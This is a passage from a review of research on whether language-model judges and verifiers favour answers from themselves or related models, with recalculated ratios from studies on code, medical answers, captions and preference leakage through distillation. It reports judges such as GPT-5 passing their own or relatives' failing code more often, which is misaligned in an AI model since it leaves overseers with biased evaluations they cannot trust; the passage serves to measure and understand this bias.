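| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) | 0.031 (0.000 to 0.062) |
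| All four | 0.551 | 0.483 | 0.067 (0.053 to 0.084) | 0.066 (0.045 to 0.089) |

An average lift of 0.067 means that a candidate that wins 50 of 100 comparisons when unrelated judges decide would win about 57 when a related judge does. The lift was 0.039 on prompts from WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, and 0.077 on the other two collections. Across 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and ways of handling ties, it ranged from 0.039 to 0.231.

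The second run was meant to show whether compressing the judges' weights had affected the results. The main judges' weights were stored at reduced precision to save memory, while the second run used smaller judges at a higher precision (float16). These smaller judges gave 3,168 verdicts on 66 prompts. The average lift hardly changed, but the Qwen family's lift halved and the Gemma family's rose. Only the Gemma and Yi lifts were clearly above zero.

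The second run may also have measured self-preference rather than a preference for related models. Both runs used the same candidate answers, and the researchers don't specify whether the larger or smaller models wrote them. They state that no judge assessed its own answers, which would rule out the larger models as the writers in the main run. But if the smaller models wrote the answers, each judge in the second run was assessing its own work, so that run can't confirm a preference for related models.

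#### The human check

The researchers used human verdicts to test whether better answers could explain the lift. They dropped one of their three annotators, whose labels barely agreed with the others'. The remaining two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the pairs where these two agreed, the AI judges' combined verdict matched theirs 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common human verdict.

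All four judges gave verdicts on 248 of these pairs. The odds that a judge favoured a candidate were 1.45 times as high when the two were related, and 1.47 times as high after the researchers adjusted for the human verdicts.

The adjustment for candidate strength could hardly have changed the result, because strength already cancels out when all four judges see every pair. The human labels would be more useful for checking who was right when a related judge disagrees with the other three, by seeing which side people agree with.

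#### What happens without the Qwen judge

Removing the Qwen judge lowers the average lift from 0.067 to 0.037, but most of that fall comes from the way the researchers calculate the average. Removing any other judge raises the lift to between 0.071 and 0.091.

With the Qwen judge excluded, the other three judges give candidates from their own families an average share of 0.527 and unrelated candidates an average of 0.491. The calculation subtracts the second average from the first. The Qwen candidate, the strongest of the four, counts only towards the second average, with a share of 0.544 from these judges. The comparison therefore sets three weaker candidates against a group that includes the strongest one.

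If we leave the Qwen candidate's shares out of the second average as well, that average drops to 0.464 and the lift is 0.063. Repeating this for each of the other judges gives lifts of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. Qwen therefore doesn't stand out, and the preference doesn't depend on any single judge.

### Medical answers, captions and causal diagrams

Other tests cover newer models and different kinds of answers, though most of them measure family preference less carefully.

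In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in the missing term in 3,800 medical exam questions. In February and March 2026, nine judges, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with a sample answer for guidance. When a judge was related to the model that answered, the researchers compared its marks with the average marks from judges in other families for the same answers.

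In five of the six related pairs, the judge marked its relative's answers correct more often than unrelated judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct 6.2 points less often than unrelated judges did. The confidence intervals for all six differences excluded zero.

But these differences also include each judge's general leniency. If a judge marks 60% of all answers correct and the other judges mark 52% correct, it will score its relatives about 8 points higher than the other judges do, even if it treats every model alike. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may be strict with all models, not just its relative. To separate favouritism from leniency, we would need to subtract the judge's difference from the other judges on unrelated models' answers.

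Ten physicians also marked the answers and reached a majority verdict on 98% of them, which gives the study a good human reference. Philipp and colleagues used these verdicts to measure the judges' accuracy, but not in this analysis. They could have compared how often each judge passed answers from related and unrelated models that the physicians had rejected.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* extends the question to models that process images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images and then scored all the captions, once with human captions for comparison and once without. The researchers put every judge's average scores on a common scale to remove differences in leniency, then compared the judges' scores for each candidate. A result of +1 means a judge scored a candidate one standard deviation higher than the average judge did.

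Four models built on Qwen language models gave one another 12 scores, 9 of which were above zero. LLaVA-1.5 gave +1.40 to LLaVA-NeXT and +1.30 to LLaVA-OneVision, two successors that inherited data or components from earlier LLaVA models. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also strongly favoured each other.

These numbers don't show how many points a related caption gained. If the judges nearly agree about a candidate, a tiny difference produces a large standardised score. One extreme judge can also push the rest above zero. When the judges had human captions, LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen2.5-VL so low (−3.25) that most other judges' results for that model were positive, whether or not they were related to it. We also can't tell which judges were right, because the calculation includes no human ratings.

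In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) found no preference for a related model. They asked models to read academic papers and produce diagrams of cause and effect. Their judge, DeepSeek v3.2, was related to one of the candidates, DeepSeek R1, so they compared its scores with those of Gemini 3 Flash on outputs from R1 and two unrelated models.

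The two judges' average scores differed by 0.128 on R1's outputs, 0.114 on those of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 on those of QwQ 32B, a Qwen model. Comparing these gaps removes the effect of general leniency, unlike in the medical study, because a judge that is equally generous to every model produces the same gap for all three. The gap for R1 was 0.006 to 0.014 larger than the other two. Saklad and colleagues explain the sign of the gap in opposite ways in different tables, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek v3.2 was slightly more lenient or harsher towards R1.

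The test was probably too small to rule out a modest preference. The gap between the two judges' scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 across outputs, so the comparison with Llama is uncertain by about ±0.016 and the comparison with QwQ by about ±0.021. The judge also had the source text and a correct diagram to check against, which left less room for taste than there would be in judging advice or an explanation.

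Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label personality traits in answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, for example by deciding which of two answers was more polite or more confident. They checked whether model family affected the labels and found some effect, but too little to change their results. This is only indirect evidence, because a judge can call an answer more polite without considering it better.

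| Study | Judges and task | Compared with | Result for related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral models scoring answers | Human ratings | Higher scores from GPT and Claude judges; no preference from Llama or Mistral |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models choosing between answers | Judges from other families | Positive lift in all four families, from 0.034 to 0.084 |
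| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini, Gemma and GPT models marking short medical answers | Judges from other families | More generous marks in five of six pairs; harsher in one |
| *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* | Twelve image-and-text models scoring captions | The average of all the judges | Mostly positive among Qwen-based models; LLaVA-1.5 favours two successors |
| Saklad and colleagues | DeepSeek v3.2 scoring cause-and-effect diagrams | Gemini 3 Flash | No detectable preference |

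GPT and Gemma judges favoured related models in every one of these tests that included any. In the medical study, though, leniency could explain the result.

### Why Llama's results differ

The two main studies may disagree less about Llama than they seem to. Llama 3.1 had the smallest lift in *Who Judges Matters*. Even an impartial Llama judge would have had a positive lift in that panel, because the other judges favoured their own families.

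Suppose the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges each add 0.064 to their own candidate's share, while the Llama judge is impartial. Each candidate faces the other three once per prompt, so when a judge favours its own candidate, each of the others loses 0.064 in one of its three match-ups, which lowers its share by about 0.021. The Llama candidate therefore scores about 0.021 higher with the Llama judge than with the other three, even though the Llama judge doesn't favour it.

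That would give Llama a lift of 0.021 even if its judge showed no favouritism. On the same assumptions, each of the other three families would have a lift of about 0.078, close to their measured average of 0.079. Llama's measured lift was 0.034, with a confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.060, which includes 0.021, so the data are compatible with the Llama judge having no family preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare judges with people, and because a high score for one answer doesn't lower another's.

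The judging format could also matter. When a judge scores answers one at a time and nearly all of them are good, it may give full marks to both a related and an unrelated model. If it has to choose between the same two answers, a slight preference can decide the result. A Llama judge with a weak preference for its own family might therefore show it in *Who Judges Matters* but not in the other study.

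A third possibility is that the Llama 3 judges' harsh scoring hid a preference for each other's answers. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings predicted, especially for faithfulness to the source. People saw little difference in faithfulness between the models, but both Llama judges gave low scores for it, particularly to their own answers. If they scored each other's answers just as harshly, the low faithfulness scores could have cancelled out a preference on the other five qualities. The later study used Llama 3.1, which may not score this way.

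## Does the preference remain when answers can be checked?

On tasks with checkable answers, most judges still accept more wrong work from related models than from unrelated ones, usually by a modest margin. The largest published ratios come from judging computer code. They are large partly because each judge is lenient towards code it wrote itself, and partly because some related models' mistakes are harder to spot.

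### Preferring a right answer and preferring a wrong one

Checkable answers give the clearest test of whether judges favour related models, because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A program meant to sort a list fails if it returns the list unsorted, however neat the code looks. Researchers also avoid the noisy human ratings that weaken studies of open-ended answers, although a set of tests can still miss a bug.

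Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate cases where a judge rightly prefers its own correct answer from cases where it prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on 500 maths problems, 1,000 knowledge questions and a set of short programming tasks.

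On the maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons. When only one of the two answers was right and Qwen chose its own, the choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on average across seven opponents, and 53% of the time against GPT-4o. The average weights each opponent equally, and a strong model is rarely wrong where a weak one is right, so the rates for some opponents are probably based on few problems. The control by Roytburg and colleagues also suggests that much of such a figure can reflect a judge's difficulty with the question.

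Models that did better on the maths and knowledge questions tended to choose their own wrong answers more often. The same could happen with a related model's answers, but Chen and colleagues tested only the judge's own answers and left that question open.

### Twelve models marking one another's work

Pombal and colleagues used twelve models, some of them related, as both judges and candidates: three from Gemma 3, two from Llama 4, three from Qwen 3, two from Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B. In the main tests, each judge saw one answer and one criterion at a time and decided whether the answer met the criterion, without comparing it to another answer.

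A program can check the criteria in two of the three test sets, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval tests instruction following and has 541 prompts. From LiveCodeBench, the researchers used 177 programming problems dated after 4 January 2025, to reduce the chance that the problems were in the models' training data. They turned 5,685 hidden tests into criteria, and the judge had to decide whether a solution would pass each test. The third set, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. Its reference is the majority vote of five judges, one from each family.

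IFEval provides little evidence about the strongest models because they seldom fail. GPT-5 broke 32 of 834 instructions, and gpt-oss-120B broke 87. The family overestimation ratio, which compares how often a judge passes failed outputs from related and unrelated models, was 1.16 for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.75. For gpt-oss-120B it was 1.50 (1.00 to 2.16). The other ten judges had ratios between 1.03 and 1.18.

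### Taking the judge's own code out of the ratio

The ratios for code vary much more, from 0.94 for Gemma 3 12B to 11.91 for GPT-5. The ratio is 8.95 for gpt-oss-120B, and 1.62 and 1.70 for the two Claude judges.

By the paper's definition, the family average leaves out the judge's own work, but the published numbers fit only if it includes that work. GPT-5's ratio of 11.91 implies a family average of 22.4%, the rate given earlier for gpt-oss-120B alone. But GPT-5 also passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38.0%. If the 22.4% is the average of its rates for its own code and for gpt-oss-120B's, the second rate must be 6.9%:

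(38.0% + 6.9%) ÷ 2 ≈ 22.4%

The 6.9% rate corresponds to 40 of gpt-oss-120B's 578 failed tests. It also matches a separate comparison in the paper, where GPT-5 was 5.49 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of gpt-oss-120B (38.0% ÷ 6.9%). A rate of 22.4% would have given a ratio of 1.7. GPT-5's ratio for its relative gpt-oss-120B alone is therefore about 3.7 (6.9% ÷ 1.88%).

The table applies the same correction to every judge. The figures for related models alone are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates and ratios.

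| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures passed | Relatives' failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Published family ratio | Ratio for relatives alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 11.91 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 40% | 3.3% | 8.95 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 22% | 1.70 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 24% | 17% | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 29% | 13% | 13% | 1.41 | 1.0 |
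| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 10% | 9.0% | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 84% | 68% | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 61% | 58% | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 10% | 7.6% | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30% | 33% | 28% | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 53% | 51% | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60% | 57% | 61% | 0.94 | 0.9 |

Qwen 3 4B shows why the correction matters. It was lenient only towards its own code, and it passed its relatives' failing code about as often as unrelated models' failing code, yet its published ratio of 1.41 looks like a clear family preference.

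GPT-5's apparent preference is small in percentage points. It judged 97% of all tests correctly, and it wrongly passed its relative's failures only 5 points more often than unrelated models' failures. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was about 16 points, although the ratio between the two rates was only 1.2.

The result for gpt-oss-120B is far larger. It passed 40% of GPT-5's failed tests, twice the rate for its own failed tests. Its rates for the ten unrelated models average 3.3% and so add up to 33%, which means that even the highest of them must be below its rate for GPT-5.

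Each GPT judge had only one related model in the sample, so both results depend on a single pair of models. The published confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because their calculation counts every failed test as separate evidence. Each problem has about 32 tests, and one faulty program can fail many of them for the same reason.

### Are the relatives' mistakes harder to spot?

GPT-5's code passed 94% of the tests and gpt-oss-120B's passed 90%, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 4B. Each GPT judge's relative therefore codes well, while some of the unrelated candidates code poorly, so differences in how subtle their mistakes are could explain some of the family ratio.

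To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by the twelve judges' combined accuracy and recalculated the ratio within each group, but only for self-preference. The table shows four of the groups, leaving out the programs that the judges assessed least and most accurately.

| Judge | All programs | 50–60% accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
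| gpt-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's leniency towards its own code shrank but remained large in three of these groups. For gpt-oss-120B, the confidence intervals in the 50–60% and 60–70% groups include 1, so difficulty may explain its self-preference there. The grouping is imperfect because the judge under test and its relatives contribute to the accuracy figure, so a program they favour will look harder to assess than it is.

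The paper's one-to-one comparisons allow a partial check of family preference, for which it has no equivalent table. They compare GPT-5's leniency towards its own code with its leniency towards code from three other strong models. GPT-5 passed 38.0% of its own failures, and dividing that rate by each published ratio gives the share of the other model's failures that it passed.

| Candidate judged by GPT-5 | Related to GPT-5? | Failures in code that judges assessed with under 70% accuracy | Published ratio, own to other | Failures GPT-5 passed |
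|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Yes | 68% | 5.49 | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 69% | 6.23 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | No | 44% | 19.05 | 2.0% |

The failures of gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally hard to spot, and GPT-5 passed them at rates less than one percentage point apart. Chance could easily produce a gap that small with a few hundred failures from each model. Most of GPT-5's apparent family preference on code therefore seems to come from comparing gpt-oss-120B with models that are weaker at coding. GPT-5's preference for its own code is much harder to explain this way. On tests that both GPT models had failed, GPT-5 was about seven times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's, although the interval runs from 3.9 to 23.5.

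Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for gpt-oss-120B's leniency towards GPT-5. About 65% of GPT-5's failures came from code that the judges assessed with under 70% accuracy, a slightly smaller share than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet gpt-oss-120B passed 40% of GPT-5's failures and can't have passed more than 33% of Claude's. The paper doesn't report the judge's exact rate for Claude, so the gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 40 percentage points.

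The earlier finding that judges from different families share some errors can't show whether related models share more errors than unrelated ones, because the study used only one judge from each family. The finding also rests on only five IFEval instructions, with twelve answers each, and about 150 tests of code.

### Medical advice checked against other judges

On HealthBench, the judges showed no general preference for related models. A family ratio below 1 means that the judge gave related models less undeserved credit than it gave unrelated ones. The published ratio was 1.37 for GPT-5, 1.10 for gpt-oss-120B, 1.02 to 1.22 for the Gemma judges and 1.00 to 1.06 for the Qwen judges. It was 0.89 and 0.91 for the Claude judges, 0.72 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.78 for Llama 4 Scout.

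These ratios also seem to include each judge's own answers. Without those answers, GPT-5's ratio falls to about 1.2, while the Llama ratios hardly change. GPT-5 gave undeserved credit on about 6.5% of the criteria that gpt-oss-120B failed, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick gave undeserved credit on about 18% of the criteria that Scout failed, compared with 24% for unrelated models.

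The two Llama models' self-preference ratios stayed at about 0.7 and 0.8 when the researchers compared each judge's own answers only with those of similarly good models. This suggests that obvious faults in Llama's answers don't fully explain its low ratios, even though the two models scored lowest on HealthBench. Llama may instead be harsh on its own answers, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. The same adjustment lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95, and raised Claude Haiku's from 0.90 to 1.13. This check again covers only self-preference.

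Despite GPT-5's ratio for its relative gpt-oss-120B, its overall score for that model was 1.5 points out of 100 below the reference, after adjustment for each judge's general leniency. The ratio counts only undeserved credit, while the overall score also reflects deserved credit that GPT-5 withheld.

The reference also affects this result, because gpt-oss-120B is one of the five voting judges. If it overrates its own answers, the reference score will be too high, and a fair judge will seem harsh by comparison. When the researchers removed the GPT family's vote, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, but they didn't repeat the calculation for related models.

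### Verifying solutions within and across families

Judges also serve as verifiers, which decide whether to accept a solution or ask for another attempt. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, maths and science questions. Each verifier reasoned through a solution before calling it correct or incorrect. They compared each verifier's verdicts on its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

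Among the 21 models with instruction or reasoning training, better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and related models, and slightly fewer from other model families. The paper charts these acceptance rates but doesn't give exact values.

The researchers measured the practical effect as verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

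Suppose a solver is right on 60 of 100 problems, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right and 12 wrong solutions, so 82% of what it accepts is correct, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60%. If it instead accepts 60% of the wrong solutions because a related model wrote them, it accepts 24 wrong solutions and the gain falls to 9 points. In the real data for Qwen 3 and DeepSeek, the gain was largest across families, smaller within a family, and close to zero when a model checked its own work.

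These results point in the same direction as the ratios for code, but they have the same weakness, because Lu and colleagues didn't match the wrong solutions for difficulty. The models related to a strong verifier may also be strong, so their remaining mistakes are subtle. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models also often check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Mistakes that remain after such a check are probably harder for any verifier to catch.

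The study's grouping of models may also make the difference between results within and across families look too small. It treats DeepSeek and Qwen as separate families, even though DeepSeek built the DeepSeek models in the study, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on Qwen models. Some of the comparisons across families therefore involve related models. In a comparison of 12 models by the similarity of their solutions, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models that resembled them, both within families and across them.

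Training to reason also seemed to widen the contrast. After this training, Qwen 3 models solved far more problems, but as verifiers they accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their relatives. They also gained more than before from checking other families' solutions. However, the relatives had received the same training, so the verifiers were judging different and probably subtler mistakes.

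### Does more reasoning before the verdict help?

Reasoning before a verdict can prevent mistakes without making a judge more impartial. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong maths answers less often when they first reasoned step by step. The rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5 32B. Models built for long reasoning usually did better still, but they were judging different answers, because each model judged its own.

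Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval and found that family preference did not fall. GPT-5's published family ratio was 1.28 at low effort, 1.17 at medium and 1.26 at high. Claude's rose from 1.10 at its default setting to 1.40, 1.46 and 1.53 as effort increased, while its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%. Excluding Claude's own answers makes the rise smaller, from roughly 1.2 to 1.4, and the confidence intervals for the default and high settings overlap.

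The two studies can both be right because one measures a rate and the other a ratio. Suppose that reasoning makes a judge accept 20% of unrelated models' failures instead of 40%, and 30% of its relatives' failures instead of 44%. The judge now makes fewer mistakes about both groups, but the ratio of its relatives' rate to the unrelated models' rate has risen from 1.1 to 1.5. A ranking could therefore become less fair even as the individual verdicts improve. After controlling for difficult questions, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference.

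## Do judges favour models trained on a relative's outputs?

Some judges favour models trained on a relative's outputs. When researchers trained copies of one base model on answers from different models, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o each mostly favoured the copy trained on its own answers, while Llama 3.3 showed little sign of doing so. The copies shared no weights with the models that wrote the answers, so training data alone can create the preference. Nearly all the evidence comes from one set of experiments on models from 2024.

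### One starting model, several teachers

Li and colleagues released these experiments as a preprint in 2025 and presented them at the ICLR conference in 2026. The three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from pretrained versions without any chat training, because the chat versions might already have been trained on other models' outputs.

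The three Mistral students therefore started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts, and differed only in which teacher's answers they learned from. Each pair of students answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged which student did better.

Both teachers read the same answers, so a difference between their verdicts can't come from one student being better.

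### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues combine the two teachers' verdicts on a pair of students into one number:

leakage score = ½ × [(own₁ − mean₁) ÷ mean₁ + (own₂ − mean₂) ÷ mean₂]

Here own₁ is the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and mean₁ is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The second half is the same calculation for the other student.

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its mean is 50%. Its own teacher's figure is 10 points higher, which is 20% of the mean, so the score is 20%. For two Mistral students on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini did. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o did. The students' individual scores are 19.9% and 16.9%, which average to an overall score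 of 18.4%.

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give a student. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. For example, if the weaker student wins 30% of comparisons under its own teacher and 10% under the other, the gap is 20 points but the score is 31%. Small differences between scores therefore don't mean much.

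The table gives the average score over the two tests. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a further experiment.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
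| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Three repeat runs with the Mistral students gave nearly the same scores. Rewording the judges' instructions had a larger effect, raising the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and for GPT-4o and Llama from −1.5% to 4.5%. In an Arena-Hard significance test that excluded the Claude pairs, the scores for the two Gemini pairs were significantly above zero for both base models, but the score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair was not.

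The effect also appeared in Chinese. With Qwen3 8B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the average score was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. The Chinese scores differed widely between the two tests, with 12.3% on AlpacaEval and 51.8% on Arena-Hard.

### Which judge is responsible?

The leakage score is the same whether both judges lean towards their own students or only one does.

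The third judge taught neither student, so its verdicts give some idea of where the gap comes from. The table shows how often the first student in each pair of Mistral students won on AlpacaEval.

| Students compared | GPT-4o judging | Llama 3.3 judging | Gemini 1.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's student against Gemini's | 55.1% | 49.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama's student against Gemini's | 43.1% | 39.5% | 22.6% |
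| GPT-4o's student against Llama's | 61.6% | 60.3% | 65.8% |

In the first row, Llama, whose outputs trained neither student, judges the two equal. Compared with Llama's verdicts, GPT-4o's favour its own student by 5.6 points and Gemini's favour its own by 12.7 points. Both judges seem to favour their own students, Gemini about twice as much as GPT-4o.

Gemini's verdicts account for all of the 19.8% leakage score in the second row, so the score isn't evidence that Llama favoured its own student. Llama gave that student fewer wins than GPT-4o did. The pattern is the same for the Qwen students, where Llama gave its own student a 42.9% win rate against Gemini's student and GPT-4o gave it 50.1%.

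In the third row, GPT-4o and Llama almost agree that GPT-4o's student is better, so the score is near zero. Perhaps neither judge favours its own student, or the two judges have similar tastes. Llama's score with Claude is also close to zero, which makes it more likely that Llama has little preference for its students. That would fit with the results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found no family preference in the Llama judges they tested.

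An outside judge also has preferences, so Li and colleagues had three people compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. The annotators agreed with one another 78.6% of the time on average, and their majority verdict served as the reference. People gave Gemini's student 47% of the wins against GPT-4o's student, while Gemini gave it 59.8% on the same questions. Against Llama's student, people gave it 64% and Gemini 82.9%.

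GPT-4o also judged its own student more favourably than people did, by 5 or 6 points, but with 100 questions a gap of that size could easily be chance. Llama judged its student 3 points more favourably than people did in one comparison and 10 points less favourably in the other. The comparison with human verdicts therefore supports a real bias in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it remains uncertain whether GPT-4o and Llama are biased.

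The experiments show that training data can make a judge prefer one of two otherwise identical models, but the judge may be responding to a style its student has picked up rather than to the relationship itself. Li and colleagues found that the judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, and that rewriting the answers in a neutral style or format lowered the largest scores.

### How far the preference travels

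Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. In this comparison, the students trained on those answers were all Mistral 7B models, and the teachers traced back to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Relationship | Who wrote the training answers | Who judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two models | 23.6% |
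| Inheritance, same prompts | Mistral students of those two | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | Mistral students of those two | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

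In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs wrote answers, and a second Mistral model was trained on those answers. The score hardly fell, even though the second model was never trained on GPT-4o's own text. New prompts made no clear difference either, so the students must be learning general habits and not just answers to particular questions.

The drop within a family is harder to interpret, because the judges change as well as the relationship. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a judge that often can't tell two answers apart will show less of any preference it has. Suppose one judge would give its relative's student 60% of the wins, and the other judge would give that student 40%. If both judges instead picked at random in half of all comparisons, the figures would become 55% and 45%, and the score would halve from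 20% to 10%.

Weak judges are a less likely explanation for the 8.9%, since GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both strong models. But most of the bias in the original pair seems to come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Gemini 1.5 Pro may be less biased than Flash when judging these students. To separate the effect of how closely a judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers from the judge's general tendencies, we would need to train students on answers from GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as well, then compare how each judge scores its own students with how it scores its relatives' students.

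### How much a student has to learn from its teacher

Real training sets usually mix sources. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the teacher. The rest came either from people or from a range of other models. The leakage score rose roughly in line with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which it vanished, so even a small amount of GPT-4o data in a training set should produce a small effect.

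Smaller students tended to have somewhat higher scores. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the average score fell from 26.8% for a 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model to 23.4% for the 8-billion version, and from 31.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 25.6% for the largest. The trend isn't smooth, since the 3-billion-weight model scored highest of the five Qwen2.5 students, at 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mainly the surface features that recur in its teacher's answers, such as format, because it can't learn much else.

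The method of training made a larger difference:

| How the student learned from the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Preference training on the teacher's choices between answers | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers shown in the prompt | −2.7% |

In the preference training, the student first learned from answers written by people, and the teacher then chose between two sampled answers to each prompt. A score of 5.2% may not differ from zero, since rewording the judges' instructions changed the GPT-4o and Llama score on Arena-Hard by about that much. Including four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt had no visible effect, perhaps because so few answers reveal little about a teacher's habits.

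### Where the effect is largest

GPT-4o sorted the questions by subject. The score was 7.7% for maths, between 16% and 18% for business, daily life and science, 21.0% for writing and 31.4% for programming. Maths answers are usually right or wrong, which limits how much a judge's taste can affect the verdict. One sentence in the paper says leakage is greater on objective questions, but this contradicts the chart and the sentences before it.

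Li and colleagues class programming as subjective because a task can have many acceptable solutions. The judges also had to assess the code by reading it, without running it, so they may have relied on how it was laid out and explained.

The researchers also sorted the judges' reasons for their verdicts by criterion. Scores ranged from 27.9% when a judge mentioned completeness to 32.4% when it mentioned fairness and responsibility, a difference too small to show that any one criterion accounts for the preference.

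### Vicuna on two leaderboards

To see whether the effect appears in public rankings, Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 judges, and LMArena, where people vote. Three of the models were the 7, 13 and 33 billion-weight versions of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

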